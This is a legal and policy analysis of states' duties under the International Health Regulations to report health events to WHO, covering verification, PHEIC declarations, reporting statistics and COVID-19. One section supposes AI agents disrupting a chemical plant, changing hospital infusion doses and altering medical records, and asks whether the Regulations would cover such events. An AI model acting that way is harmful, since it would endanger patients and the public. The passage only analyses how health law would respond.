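The 1951 regulations had a simpler deadline. As Villarreal describes them, a state had 24 hours to report an area infected with one of six diseases, starting when it learned of the infection. This was possible because the diseases were listed, so nobody had to judge whether an event was serious enough to report. A duty that covers any serious event requires someone to make that judgment, and a slow government can claim it is still assessing the event.

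Villarreal also describes an advantage of the present rules over the 1969 regulations, under which the 24-hour duty applied to the first case of a listed disease that was neither imported nor transferred. Article 6 has no exception for imported or transferred cases, so X must notify even if the poison got into the mix in Y.

Article 7 also applies to X, because an outbreak with no known cause is an unusual event. Under Article 7, all of Article 6 applies, including the 24-hour deadline, and X must provide all relevant public health information. X therefore could not report the deaths but leave out its suspicion about the batter mix. If the police suspected someone of tampering with the mix, X would have to share what the investigation revealed about the danger to health, but probably not the suspect's name.

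After notifying WHO of an event, the state must keep sending it timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information under Article 6, including, where possible, laboratory results and the source of the risk. It must also report, when necessary, any difficulties it faces and the support it needs. The article does not specify how often the state must send updates or when it may stop. When the laboratory in X identifies barium on 9 March, X sends the result as an update, five days after its notification was due.

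### When the state cannot answer the questions

Suppose instead that the hospital had admitted only three patients on Monday night, none had died, and the doctors could not tell whether the cases were connected. The ministry might then be unable to answer the four questions with any confidence. Article 8 covers this situation, since it applies to events that do not require notification, particularly those for which there is too little information to complete the decision instrument.

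Under the 2005 text, a state "may" keep WHO informed of such events and consult it about suitable health measures. Since the 2024 amendments, the word has been "should", and the consultation should take place "in a timely manner". Phelan and Gostin stress that negotiators deliberately chose "should" over "shall", the word the IHR use for binding duties, and note that "timely" sets no actual limit. A government that said nothing about the three patients would be ignoring what the other parties expect of it, but it would be hard to accuse it of a clear breach. The older "may" remains in force for the minority of states to which the amendments do not apply.

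Consultation is attractive to a government that is unsure, because the government can ask WHO to help assess the evidence, and WHO must handle what it learns under the same confidentiality rules as a notification.

Article 8 applies when officials lack the information to complete the flowchart, such as how many people are ill or whether the cases have anything in common. If they can answer "yes" to two of its questions, they must notify, even if the cause is unknown. X has 14 patients and two deaths, so it cannot consult instead of notifying on the grounds that the laboratory has not finished its work.

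### When WHO hears from somebody else

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than state notifications, which according to Phelan and Gostin could include scientists, health workers, journalists and civil society groups. WHO must assess such a report, inform the state in which the event is reportedly happening, and try to get the report verified before acting on it. WHO's overview *International Health Regulations* lists both notification and verification as obligations of states.

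Under Article 10, a state that receives a request for verification has 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to provide the public health information it has on the status of the event. It must also supply the information needed for an assessment under Article 6, though Article 10 sets no separate time limit for that.

WHO staff asked X about the news story at 09:00 on Wednesday, so X must send whatever information it has by 09:00 on Thursday, six hours before its notification is due. If the ministry had worked more slowly, it could still have been within the 48 hours allowed for its assessment, but the deadline for answering WHO would have been the same.

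Verification is an important check on the weakness in Article 6. A government largely controls when its own assessment ends, and so when the 24 hours for notification begin, but it does not control when WHO sends a verification request. However, WHO has to hear about the event first, which is more likely in a port with a local news website than in a remote village or a country without a free press. A reluctant government can also meet the deadline by replying that it has very little information.

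WHO must then offer to assess the danger with the state, and may offer to send experts for an on-site assessment. The state can decline. If it does and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share the information it has with other states, taking into account that state's views. Before 2024 the word here was also "may". Phelan and Gostin suggest that such changes were probably a response to the first weeks of COVID-19, when WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from unofficial sources.

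People who send these reports get rather weak protection. Article 9 requires WHO to make the information available to States Parties, and WHO may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor in X who wanted to warn WHO against the ministry's wishes would have to trust WHO to decide that confidentiality was justified. Fear of reprisals should be a sufficient reason, but Article 9 doesn't mention it.

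### When another country finds part of the evidence

Article 9 also requires other governments to send WHO any evidence they receive of the event within 24 hours, as far as practicable. The Ebola patient's arrival in Germany is an example of such evidence.

The doctors in Country Z learned at 10:00 on Thursday that their patient had eaten the fritters in X. Z should therefore inform WHO by 10:00 on Friday. It doesn't have to find out what was in the fritters or check whether X has already reported. If Z's only evidence had been a phone call from its embassy in X, without a patient or a contaminated product, Article 9 would not have required a report.

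On Tuesday 9 March at 11:00, Country Y learns from X that batter mix exported from Y contains barium. Y now has evidence of contaminated exports, so it should inform WHO by 11:00 on Wednesday, again as far as practicable.

Y may also have an event of its own. If inspectors find barium in the factory, Y must assess the finding with the decision instrument, even if nobody in Y is ill. Y would probably have to notify WHO, since the contamination is unusual and Y has already exported some of the product.

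Once the cause is discovered, Y must therefore report too, and X must still report because people there are still falling ill. The two reports would contain different information. Y can tell WHO which batches left the factory, and X can report what its hospitals know about the poison's effects on patients and which treatments work.

### Whom WHO tells

A government that notifies WHO does not thereby notify the world. Article 11 requires WHO to send other states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. But this duty is subject to a restriction. WHO may not make information from a state's notification, consultation or report about a risk abroad generally available to other states until one of these conditions is met:

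- the Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or that the affected state lacks the capacity to carry them out; or
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures immediately.

The state that supplied the information can also agree to an earlier release. WHO must consult the state where the event is occurring before making the information available. After sharing it with other states, WHO may also inform the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

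In the example, WHO might have X's notification from Thursday but not be free to circulate it widely. That could change if the sailor's case in Z leads WHO to confirm that the contamination has crossed a border, or if there is good evidence that shops in several countries are selling the mix. Until then, officials in a country where the same product is on sale may know only what they can read on the news website.

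Restricting how WHO shares early reports has a real drawback. Phelan and Gostin argue that these reports are most useful when WHO shares them openly with all its members. The restriction is understandable, because a health minister may be more willing to report an event if the report does not immediately close foreign markets to the country's food. The 2024 amendments left this compromise largely unchanged.

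The restriction does not cover what WHO learns from unofficial sources. If a government stays silent, WHO may pass on a journalist's version of events, so reporting early gives the government some influence over how the information spreads. This incentive is probably mild, because it matters little to a government that expects nobody to find out.

WHO also informs other international organisations. Under the 2005 text of Article 6, it had to do so only for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and immediately, if a state's report concerned the agency's field. The 2024 amendments extended this to any other competent intergovernmental organisation. For a contaminated food product, that could be the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Phelan and Gostin observe that the sharing goes in one direction only. If the FAO heard first about barium in Y's flour mills, the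 IHR would not oblige it to tell WHO.

### The Director-General's decision

Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC after considering

- the information from the states where the event is occurring,
- the decision instrument,
- the advice of the Emergency Committee,
- scientific principles and the available evidence, and
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

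A Director-General who believes a PHEIC is occurring first consults the states where it is occurring. If they agree, the Emergency Committee gives its views on temporary recommendations. These are non-binding advice about health measures, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. If the states do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks the committee whether the event is a PHEIC before deciding. In the example, the consultation starts at 10:00 on Monday 8 March, so X and Z have until 10:00 on Wednesday to reach agreement with the Director-General.

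Neither country has a veto. Under Article 49, the Director-General invites the affected states to present their views to the committee, but they may not ask to postpone the meeting to do so. The Director-General makes the final decision and is not bound by the states' views or the committee's advice.

The 2024 amendments changed several provisions in these articles that referred to the state in whose territory the event "arises". They now refer to the state or states where it "is occurring". The change affects whom the Director-General consults, who may address the committee, and which states may nominate an expert to it. Phelan and Gostin note that this allows flexibility once an event has spread beyond one country, although it may complicate the committee's membership as the event develops. Under the old wording, someone could have argued that the poisonings "arose" in Y, where the barium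 got into the mix, and that Y was the country to consult. Under the new wording, the countries to consult are clearly X and Z, where people are ill. Y would also be consulted if the contamination in its factory were continuing.

States considered a formal alert below the level of a PHEIC but did not adopt one. Phelan and Gostin report that critics had warned that an intermediate level could fragment the system further. As a result, an event that X has notified can remain under assessment for weeks without any public status, and many such events never become a PHEIC. The Director-General must now also consider whether a PHEIC amounts to a pandemic emergency, though a poisoning could never qualify as one.

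Under Article 12, the Director-General can make the decision before the cause is known. When the Director-General first contacts X and Z on 8 March, the laboratory has not yet found the barium. The number of patients, their appearance in a second country and the possibility that shops elsewhere are selling the same product would be enough to start the consultation. The laboratory result the next day would help doctors choose a treatment and help other governments identify which packets to remove from sale.

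## Does the duty really cover every cause?

The duty to assess and report covers almost anything that could make people ill, including poisons, radiation and deliberate attacks. WHO's records show that it handles such events, though most of the events it records are infectious diseases. However, every public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) formally declared so far has involved a virus.

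### Nine emergencies, all involving viruses

WHO had declared nine PHEICs by early December 2026.

| Declared | Emergency | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | August 2010 |
| May 2014 | International spread of polio | Still in force |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | March 2016 |
| February 2016 | Clusters of birth defects and nerve disorders, suspected to come from Zika virus | November 2016 |
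| July 2019 | Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | June 2020 |
| January 2020 | COVID-19 | May 2023 |
| July 2022 | Mpox | May 2023 |
| August 2024 | Mpox, with a new variant | September 2025 |
| May 2026 | Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | Still in force |

None of the nine began with a chemical, a radiation leak or a known attack. WHO convened no Emergency Committee over the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the use of chemical weapons in Syria or the cholera outbreak in Haiti, so even a large bacterial epidemic has not led to a PHEIC. WHO may still have received notifications of these events, because notification comes earlier and has a lower threshold.

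Two of the nine do show that an emergency can be declared before anyone has settled its cause. In February 2016 the Director-General declared one over clusters of microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads, and of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The link with Zika was only suspected then, and WHO did not describe it as a scientific consensus until April. The COVID-19 declaration likewise did not depend on knowing where the virus had come from, which people still dispute.

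In the most recent declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General applied each of the definition's three parts. The event was extraordinary because one Congolese province had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, the true number was probably much higher, and no approved vaccine or specific treatment existed. It endangered other states because two travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had already tested positive in Kampala, Uganda. It also required international coordination. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Congolese outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and the next day the Director-General determined that it was still a PHEIC.

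A poisoning could easily be extraordinary and need international help. It would be less likely to meet the second part of the definition, since chemical poisoning doesn't usually spread from person to person.

### What WHO records below the level of an emergency

WHO tracks possible international health threats in an internal database, the Event Management System. WHO (2022) published a breakdown of the events from 2001 to 2020 that it had substantiated, meaning it had confirmed a hazard or an abnormal number of cases.

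| Hazard | World | Africa | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4,018 (80%) | 1,512 (90%) | 947 (78%) | 521 (74%) |
| Animal or zoonotic disease | 266 (5%) | 34 (2%) | 79 (7%) | 35 (5%) |
| Disaster | 238 (5%) | 67 (4%) | 11 (1%) | 15 (2%) |
| Food safety | 236 (5%) | 25 (1%) | 85 (7%) | 90 (13%) |
| Contaminated or faulty medical product | 76 (2%) | 2 (under 1%) | 41 (3%) | 16 (2%) |
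| Chemical | 73 (1%) | 16 (1%) | 14 (1%) | 16 (2%) |
| Other | 106 (2%) | 15 (1%) | 31 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| **Total** | **5,013** | **1,671** | **1,208** | **702** |

Excluding the first two rows leaves 729 events, about 15% of the total. The "other" row combines radiation with malnutrition, "societal" hazards and unidentified hazards, so there were at most 106 radiation events in twenty years, and probably far fewer.

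These figures cover more than notifications under Article 6, because WHO staff also enter unofficial reports that WHO has asked a state to verify, requests for help, and events that might damage WHO's reputation. The first six years of data also predate the current Regulations. Saad, Greene-Cramer and colleagues, who analysed the same database for 2002 to 2021, found a similar share of infectious disease (79%) and that WHO was the first to report 65% of substantiated events. The figures are therefore better evidence of what WHO considers within its remit than of what governments report.

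The published figures also don't separate events by intent. The categories describe the hazard, so an accidental pesticide leak and a murder with the same pesticide would presumably both be "chemical". This is consistent with a source-agnostic duty, but it means nobody can use the figures to find out how many deliberate events WHO has handled.

The differences between regions are hard to explain by differences in danger alone. WHO recorded 41 events involving medical products in the Americas and two in Africa. It seems unlikely that Africa had so few bad medicines. More plausibly, regulators and laboratories in the Americas found more of them. WHO attributes Europe's high number of food safety events partly to well-established alert networks. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* reports that the share of events classed as "disaster" or "other" in that region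 rose from 4% to 32% between 2010–2011 and 2011–2012, and was never below 29% in later years. Such a large and lasting change is probably due in part to what staff chose to record. Down To Earth's *Africa reported 30% of global acute public health events*, which covers WHO's figures up to 2022, describes a more recent rise in disasters in South-East Asia and the Western Pacific, which may be partly due to climate change.

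A legal duty to report every hazard is therefore less useful where nobody is looking for the unusual ones. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* lists 340 events reported to Australia's national focal point from within the country, and tuberculosis, legionellosis and measles account for more than two-thirds of them. Officials used to such reports could be slow to see an accident at a chemical plant as their concern. Training can partly correct for this. In the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Exercise JADE 2023* (2024), focal points could practise applying the Annex 2 decision instrument to a radiation accident.

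On its own, the all-viral list of PHEICs is weak evidence that WHO is biased against other hazards. If the nine emergencies had been drawn at random from events in the proportions above, there would be about a one-in-four chance that all of them were infectious. The wording of the definition is a better reason to expect few chemical or radiological PHEICs.

### Lead in cinnamon

In late 2023, authorities in Ecuador and the United States were investigating food products containing cinnamon with high levels of lead. Lead poisoning is plainly a "disease" under Article 1, even though no microbe causes it, and the products had crossed a border. WHO's *INFOSAN Quarterly Summary, 2023 #4* (2024) describes the response through INFOSAN, a network national food safety authorities use to exchange alerts. By 30 January 2024, the two countries' joint investigations had found no other such products in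 international distribution, and INFOSAN's secretariat had received no further reports of illness linked to the recalled products.

This was international cooperation over a non-infectious hazard, involving both the country where investigators could trace products and the country where people might have eaten them. But INFOSAN is a separate channel, so an alert there would not replace a notification through the focal point if the event also met the test in Annex 2. Outsiders generally can't check whether a state sent such a notification, because the Event Management System is closed to the public and WHO shares early information with focal points on a secure website.

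Specialist channels probably explain some of the small numbers in the table. They are often the sensible place to start, since a food inspector can trace a batch of cinnamon faster than an epidemiologist can. But relying on them gives states less practice in applying the general duty to the hazards that the 2005 revision added.

### Limits written into the Regulations

In slides on Articles 5 to 11, WHO (2023) explains "irrespective of origin or source" as "chemical, biological or radionuclear; or from unknown etiology" (unknown cause). This reading is broad, but four limits remain.

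The duty depends on actual or possible disease in humans, so it does not cover a collapse of the banking system, however serious, or an oil spill that kills only birds.

An event needs a closer link to disease to become a PHEIC than to be notifiable. International spread is only one of the four questions in Annex 2, so a mass poisoning in a town far from any border can be notifiable because it is serious and unusual. It can become a PHEIC only if it also poses a risk to other states "through the international spread of disease". WHO's 2022 report interprets spread broadly, including hazards carried by food and other goods or through the environment, so a toxic cloud drifting over a border should qualify, but a poisoning that stays where it began would not.

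WHO must pass nuclear notifications on to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the state still has to notify WHO, so the hand-over limits the state's duty less than it may seem. It does affect who leads the response, and it may be one reason why Fukushima never went to an Emergency Committee.

**The exclusion of policing.** A "health measure" is a procedure to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, not a police or security measure. After a nerve agent attack, the state would have to tell WHO that it had closed a contaminated park to protect the public, but not that it had arrested anyone. It would still have to report the illness, because the exclusion applies only to the response.

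**The pandemic emergency.** To count as a pandemic emergency, the alert level in force since September 2025, a PHEIC must have a communicable disease as its cause and meet all four of these conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
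- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The category fills a gap that COVID-19 exposed. WHO declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, but many people took WHO's first use of the word "pandemic", on 11 March, as the real alarm. At the time, the word had no legal meaning in the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin describe the new power as bringing WHO's alerts into line with what its members expect. The Ebola emergency of May 2026 was the first PHEIC declared since the category took effect, and the Director-General found that it did not meet the category's criteria.

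The 2024 amendments thus added a top level of alert that is not source-agnostic. This probably makes little practical difference for other hazards, because the new provisions on fair access to medical supplies apply in any PHEIC. The official Dutch publication of the amendments, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, includes antidotes and decontamination products in its definition of those supplies, which suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of infections. But a government can't request the top level of alert for a chemical disaster, even if it wants its neighbours to take the disaster as seriously as a pandemic.

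### Which events caused by AI would already count?

The Regulations do not mention software, so applying them to AI is a matter of interpretation. WHO took a step in this direction with its fact sheet *Deliberate events* (2024), which lists cyber-attacks alongside chemical, biological and radionuclear agents as threats to health and notes that the worst deliberate events could become PHEICs. But a fact sheet can't extend a treaty, and this one concerns acts intended to cause harm. An AI agent may do damage that nobody intended. That shouldn't matter under the Regulations, because the duty to report doesn't depend on intent.

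The most natural reading of the definitions gives different answers for four kinds of event.

| What happens | Is it an "event"? | Must the state notify WHO? | Could it be a PHEIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a pathogen made with an AI system's help, and people fall ill | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| An AI agent disrupts a chemical plant, and toxic gas escapes | Yes | Probably, if it harms or threatens many people | Only if the harm could cross a border |
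| An AI agent disables a hospital's systems, and patients are harmed | Yes for wrong treatment; doubtful for delayed treatment | Possibly | Doubtful |
| An AI agent copies medical records, and nobody falls ill | No | No | No |

The duty clearly applies to the pathogen. A single case of smallpox would trigger it, and so would an unfamiliar microbe that killed several people, because that would be both serious and unusual. The health ministry would have the same duty even if it never learned that the attacker had used AI. If it did learn this, Article 7 would require it to share any information that mattered for public health, such as evidence that the attacker had altered the microbe to resist a drug. It usually wouldn't have to share the name of the AI system, which would be a matter for the police.

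The duty would probably start only once something physical existed. A dangerous culture that police found in a flat before anyone fell ill would arguably be an occurrence with a potential for disease. A chatbot's answer to a question about growing the culture seems too remote to count, although it may be the last point at which an attack could easily be prevented.

A release of toxic gas also fits the definitions well, but the duty is weaker for near misses. Suppose an AI agent switches off the alarms at a chlorine plant, and an operator notices and shuts the valves by hand before any gas escapes. The incident is unusual, and for a few minutes it created a potential for disease. But nobody was hurt, nothing could spread, and no other country is likely to restrict trade, so the state would answer "yes" to only one question. Under Article 8 the state "should" still keep WHO informed, but it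 has no firm duty to do so. This gap is serious for AI because the same agent might be working at other plants where nobody is watching the valves.

The hospital is the hardest case. If the agent changes the doses that infusion pumps deliver and patients are poisoned, the poisoning is a medical condition that does significant harm. WHO's hazard category for medical products expressly covers faulty devices, which supports including it. Delayed treatment is different because the patient is already ill. If a failed computer system forces an ambulance to take a stroke patient to a more distant hospital, the failure only worsens the consequences of the stroke. A broad reading would count this as creating a potential for harm from disease. WHO records earthquakes in its database, so it doesn't require an illness in the everyday sense. But it also records events simply because a country has asked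 for help, so the practice proves little about the law.

Even a notifiable hospital failure would probably not qualify as a PHEIC. If hospitals in ten countries used the same faulty system, patients in all ten might be harmed without any disease spreading from one country to another. Comparing the system to a contaminated medicine sold abroad is reasonable as policy, but the medicine, unlike the software, carries a toxic substance across the border.

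Copying medical records, even millions of them, creates no potential for disease. It may cause distress and fraud, and the people affected may reasonably consider it a grave harm, but a health ministry would have nothing to assess under Annex 2. If the agent also altered the records, the alteration would be an event even before anyone was hurt, because a wrong blood group or a deleted allergy could kill a patient at the next operation. Whether the event was notifiable would depend on its scale. In the first hours after discovering an intrusion, officials may not know whether the agent changed anything, and consulting WHO under Article 8 would then be the natural course.

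In all of these cases the duty to notify falls on the affected state, where people are or could become ill. The rules for other states fit AI much less well than they fit infections or poisons. Article 9 covers a risk abroad only when the evidence is a human case, a carrier such as an insect, or contaminated goods. The Regulations define goods as "tangible products" and contamination as the presence of an infectious or toxic agent or matter, so an AI agent counts as neither goods nor contamination. If a state discovered that an AI agent built there was altering drug doses in foreign hospitals, Article 9 would not require it to tell WHO, though it would have to report a contaminated batch of the same drug.

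WHO would also have little to recommend beyond medical care. Disconnecting an agent or seizing the computers it runs on is hard to describe as a procedure against disease or contamination. A government would probably treat it as a security measure, which the definition of a health measure excludes. The Regulations could be used to alert other countries to the poisonings, but governments would need other laws to stop the agent.

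## Do states report, and what happens when they do not?

States report many serious events, often promptly, but nobody can say what share they report on time. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) gives a government 24 hours to report after it finishes its own assessment of an event, and outsiders rarely learn when that was. Researchers therefore use related measures, such as how long an outbreak went unnoticed or how quickly a government answered WHO. On this evidence, slow detection seems to be a bigger problem than slow reporting in poorer countries. Deliberate silence is much harder to measure, and the IHR contain little to deter it.

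### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

The most recent figures come from Africa. For *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026) sent health ministries a questionnaire about outbreaks in 2024 and obtained usable dates for 83 of them. Measles, mpox and cholera accounted for well over half of these 83 outbreaks.

| Step | Target | Median | Share meeting the target |
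|---|---|---|---|
| First illness to first patient at a health facility | Under 3 days | 4 days | 39.8% |
| First patient to notification inside the country | 1 day | Under 1 day | 73.5% |
| Detection to taking a sample | 2 days | Under 1 day | 95.1% |
| Sample taken to arrival at the laboratory | 2 days | 1 day | 76.8% |
| Arrival at the laboratory to result | 1 day | 2 days | 47.6% |
| Sample taken to result | 7 days | 3 days | 73.2% |
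| Notification to start of the response | 2 days | 1 day | 58.5% |

"Notification" here means reporting to the national level, not to WHO. Most countries did this quickly once a patient had reached a clinic. The longer delay came earlier, when people were ill but no health worker had seen them. For Marburg virus disease, a haemorrhagic fever like Ebola, that earlier delay lasted 18 days.

Some of the exceptions are worrying. Governments are trying to eradicate polio, yet the median polio outbreak took 12 days to be reported to national authorities and 47 days to be confirmed. Chronic ulcers of unknown origin were seen at a health facility within three days, but national authorities heard 29 days later, and the response began 122 days after that. This appears to have been a single outbreak, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that reports of an unnamed illness can be delayed when staff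 are used to reporting named diseases, even though the IHR treat an unknown cause as a reason to report.

Governments supplied these data, and no one independently audited them. A government that had hidden an outbreak is unlikely to have listed it in the questionnaire.

*Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, a systematic review, found longer delays. In the 16 outbreaks with known dates, the median time from onset to detection was 29 days, with a range of 7 to 80. The sevenfold difference between this review and the African study is not reliable evidence that detection has become faster, because the review's sample was small, the countries were different, and the African study measures the delay only until a patient reaches a clinic.

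Faster detection also doesn't guarantee faster reporting. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found that the median time to detection fell between 2017 and 2019 while the median time to notification rose.

All these studies probably make the record look better than it is, because they can include only outbreaks that somebody eventually found. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, for example, took its 347 outbreaks from WHO's public outbreak news and used only those with a known start date. An outbreak that died out unnoticed in a remote district, or that a ministry successfully concealed, would be missing.

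### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best-known test of the duty to report. The earliest official dates come from a Chinese government white paper, summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, so they are an interested party's account. *Crushing the curve, the role of national and international institutions* gives the date on which scientists isolated the virus. WHO's public timeline gives the dates of its question to China and China's answer.

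| Date | What happened | What the IHR required |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital in Wuhan reports several cases of unexplained pneumonia to the district disease control centre. | Local services must pass on urgent information immediately. |
| 31 December | The city's health commission publishes a notice about 27 cases, and WHO's office in China learns of the outbreak. | China must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event as notifiable. |
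| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports. | China must reply within 24 hours with the information it has. |
| 3 January | China provides information on the cases. | |
| 7 January | Scientists isolate a new coronavirus. | China must keep sending timely and detailed information, including laboratory results where possible. |
| About 12 January | WHO has the virus's genome sequence. | |
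| 30 January | The Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). | |

The cluster was almost certainly notifiable by 31 December. It was unusual because its cause was unknown, and 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in one city suggested a serious impact. Meeting these two criteria was enough to require notification, regardless of the virus's disputed origin.

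It is harder to show that China missed the deadline for notification. *Crushing the curve* describes the cases as "reported" to WHO's office on 31 December without identifying who reported them, whereas Phelan and Gostin describe WHO as learning of the outbreak from unofficial sources. If the national ministry first received an urgent report on 31 December, it could have taken 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify WHO, and still technically met the deadline on 3 January. If it received the report on 29 December, the deadline would have been 1 January.

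The verification deadline is less open to dispute. WHO asked on 1 January, so China had until 2 January to send what it knew. It clearly knew something, because the city had already published a case count. On these dates, China's reply on 3 January was late, though perhaps by only a day.

Foreign laboratories needed the virus's genome sequence to develop a specific test, and WHO received it about five days after scientists had isolated the virus. Article 6 sets no deadline for updates, so it is unclear when a delay like this becomes a breach.

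In a chronology for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, Singh and colleagues compared each step with the obligations in the IHR and found room for improvement at the local, national and international levels. According to SPS's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a summary of the article from England's National Health Service, the assessment of human-to-human and symptomless spread and the declaration of a PHEIC were not cautious enough. Most countries introduced containment measures only once the virus was clearly spreading within their borders.

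Faster notification could have had only a limited effect, because many governments did little with the weeks they had after the alarm. An earlier warning would still have given other governments more time, and a few days matter with a virus that spreads exponentially.

WHO also convened a committee in September 2020 to examine how the IHR had worked. According to WHO's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, its task included checking the status of recommendations from earlier review committees. Evidently, it was unclear how much of that earlier advice had been acted on.

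### States that cannot see the event

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and report it to the national level from its willingness to report it internationally. A ministry that has no working laboratory and one that withholds a laboratory result may look the same to WHO, but they need different remedies.

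For the first, the IHR rely on core capacities and outside support. Governments score their own capacities every year with a standard WHO questionnaire. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that 191 of 197 States Parties (97%) submitted one for 2025. In a joint external evaluation, visiting experts and the country's own officials score the capacities together. These evaluations are voluntary and much less frequent, though a few countries, such as Zambia, have been through two.

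The self-assessments are useful for planning but weak as evidence of compliance. A health ministry may give itself high scores to look competent, or low ones to support an application for funds. Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that WHO's report on 2025 gives the number of submissions without showing which capacities have improved. A 97% response rate shows that governments submit their assessments, which is much easier than running a surveillance system.

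National budgets and voluntary aid provide most of the money for these capacities. One source is the Pandemic Fund, an international fund that gives preparedness grants. WHO (2026) credits it with strengthening surveillance, laboratories and the health workforce in 2025, and with "measurable preparedness gains". This assessment may well be true, but WHO helps carry out the fund's projects, so it is partly assessing its own work.

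The 2024 amendments added a Coordinating Financial Mechanism. According to *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, it is meant to provide predictable and sustainable financing, particularly for developing countries. The mechanism mainly coordinates. It is supposed to identify gaps, help states find funds and attract voluntary contributions, but no state has to pay a fixed amount into it. States were still considering its draft terms of reference at the end of August 2026, almost a year after the amendments took effect.

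WHO's emergency funding has been shrinking. Its Contingency Fund for Emergencies released $29.4 million for 24 emergencies in 2025 but received only $10.6 million in new contributions. The committee that oversees WHO's emergency work found that donors had met 58% of that year's emergency appeal and that WHO had lost 23% of its emergency workforce.

Ramakrishnan also objects that foreign aid tends to pay more for surveillance, which donors want, than for response. This bias does not harm detection itself, but a poor country has less reason to report what its new laboratories find if it expects foreigners to take its data without helping to treat its patients.

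### States that see it and stay silent

More laboratories will not help if a government stays silent because it fears travel and trade restrictions. The IHR address this mainly by letting WHO use sources other than governments. In 2024 WHO sifted more than 1.2 million raw signals and verified 429 events with potential or actual international implications, according to the *Daily update* (2025) from that year's World Health Assembly. In 2025 it assessed 472 events and substantiated 396, according to Ramakrishnan.

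These totals do not show how many events WHO first learned of from unofficial sources. The nearest measure comes from Saad and colleagues, who found that WHO was the first to report 65% of the substantiated events in its database for 2002 to 2021. This is a rough guide, since WHO's country staff can hear of an event from a health official who has not yet sent a formal notification. Even so, if WHO had relied on notifications alone, it would probably have learned of many of these events later or missed them.

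The duty to answer WHO's questions is the only part of the system with a reasonably clear compliance rate. WHO sent states 255 verification requests in 2025, and states answered 61% within the required 24 hours. That is a poor result, because a state can meet part of the duty just by acknowledging the request. Ramakrishnan points out that WHO's report does not explain why states missed the deadline for the other 100 or so requests, or give the number they answered later.

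Some of the late answers may have come from governments that wanted to hide something, and others from an office with two employees and no one on duty at the weekend. The figure counts both together. WHO could make it much more informative by publishing how long the late answers took and how many never arrived.

Unofficial reports can also come late. In the review of fragile states, outbreaks that came to light through informal channels took the longest to detect. The numbers were very small, and these may simply have been the outbreaks that official surveillance had already missed. Even so, these delays are a reason not to treat rumours and news reports as a replacement for clinics.

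A government that notifies WHO can get technical help and public credit, and much of what it reports will stay out of the news. In 2025 WHO posted updates for other countries' focal points on 88 new and continuing events, far fewer than the number it had substantiated. Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva* records the Director-General thanking the United Kingdom at the May 2026 Assembly for notifying WHO of a hantavirus outbreak. Such thanks take little effort and are probably worthwhile, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that expects to lose a tourist season.

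### What happens to a state that breaks the rules

When a state fails to report, usually nothing formal happens. The IHR contain no fines or trade penalties and give inspectors no right of entry. In its public account of the amendments, carried by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, WHO describes itself as a secretariat "without authority to compel action by countries". WHO's Constitution lets the Assembly suspend a member's voting rights for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances", but the IHR do not attach this penalty to a failure to report.

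Under Article 56, states in a dispute should first try to settle it by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. If that fails, they may agree to refer it to the Director-General. A state may also declare in advance that it accepts compulsory arbitration, but only towards other states that have done the same. A country that believes a neighbour concealed an epidemic therefore usually cannot take that neighbour to arbitration under the IHR unless the neighbour consents.

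That leaves reporting and peer pressure. States and the Director-General report to the Assembly on how they are carrying out the IHR, and WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) is one of the resulting annual reports. Since November 2020, states have also been able to volunteer for a Universal Health and Preparedness Review, in which they assess their readiness for emergencies, but a state with something to conceal can decline.

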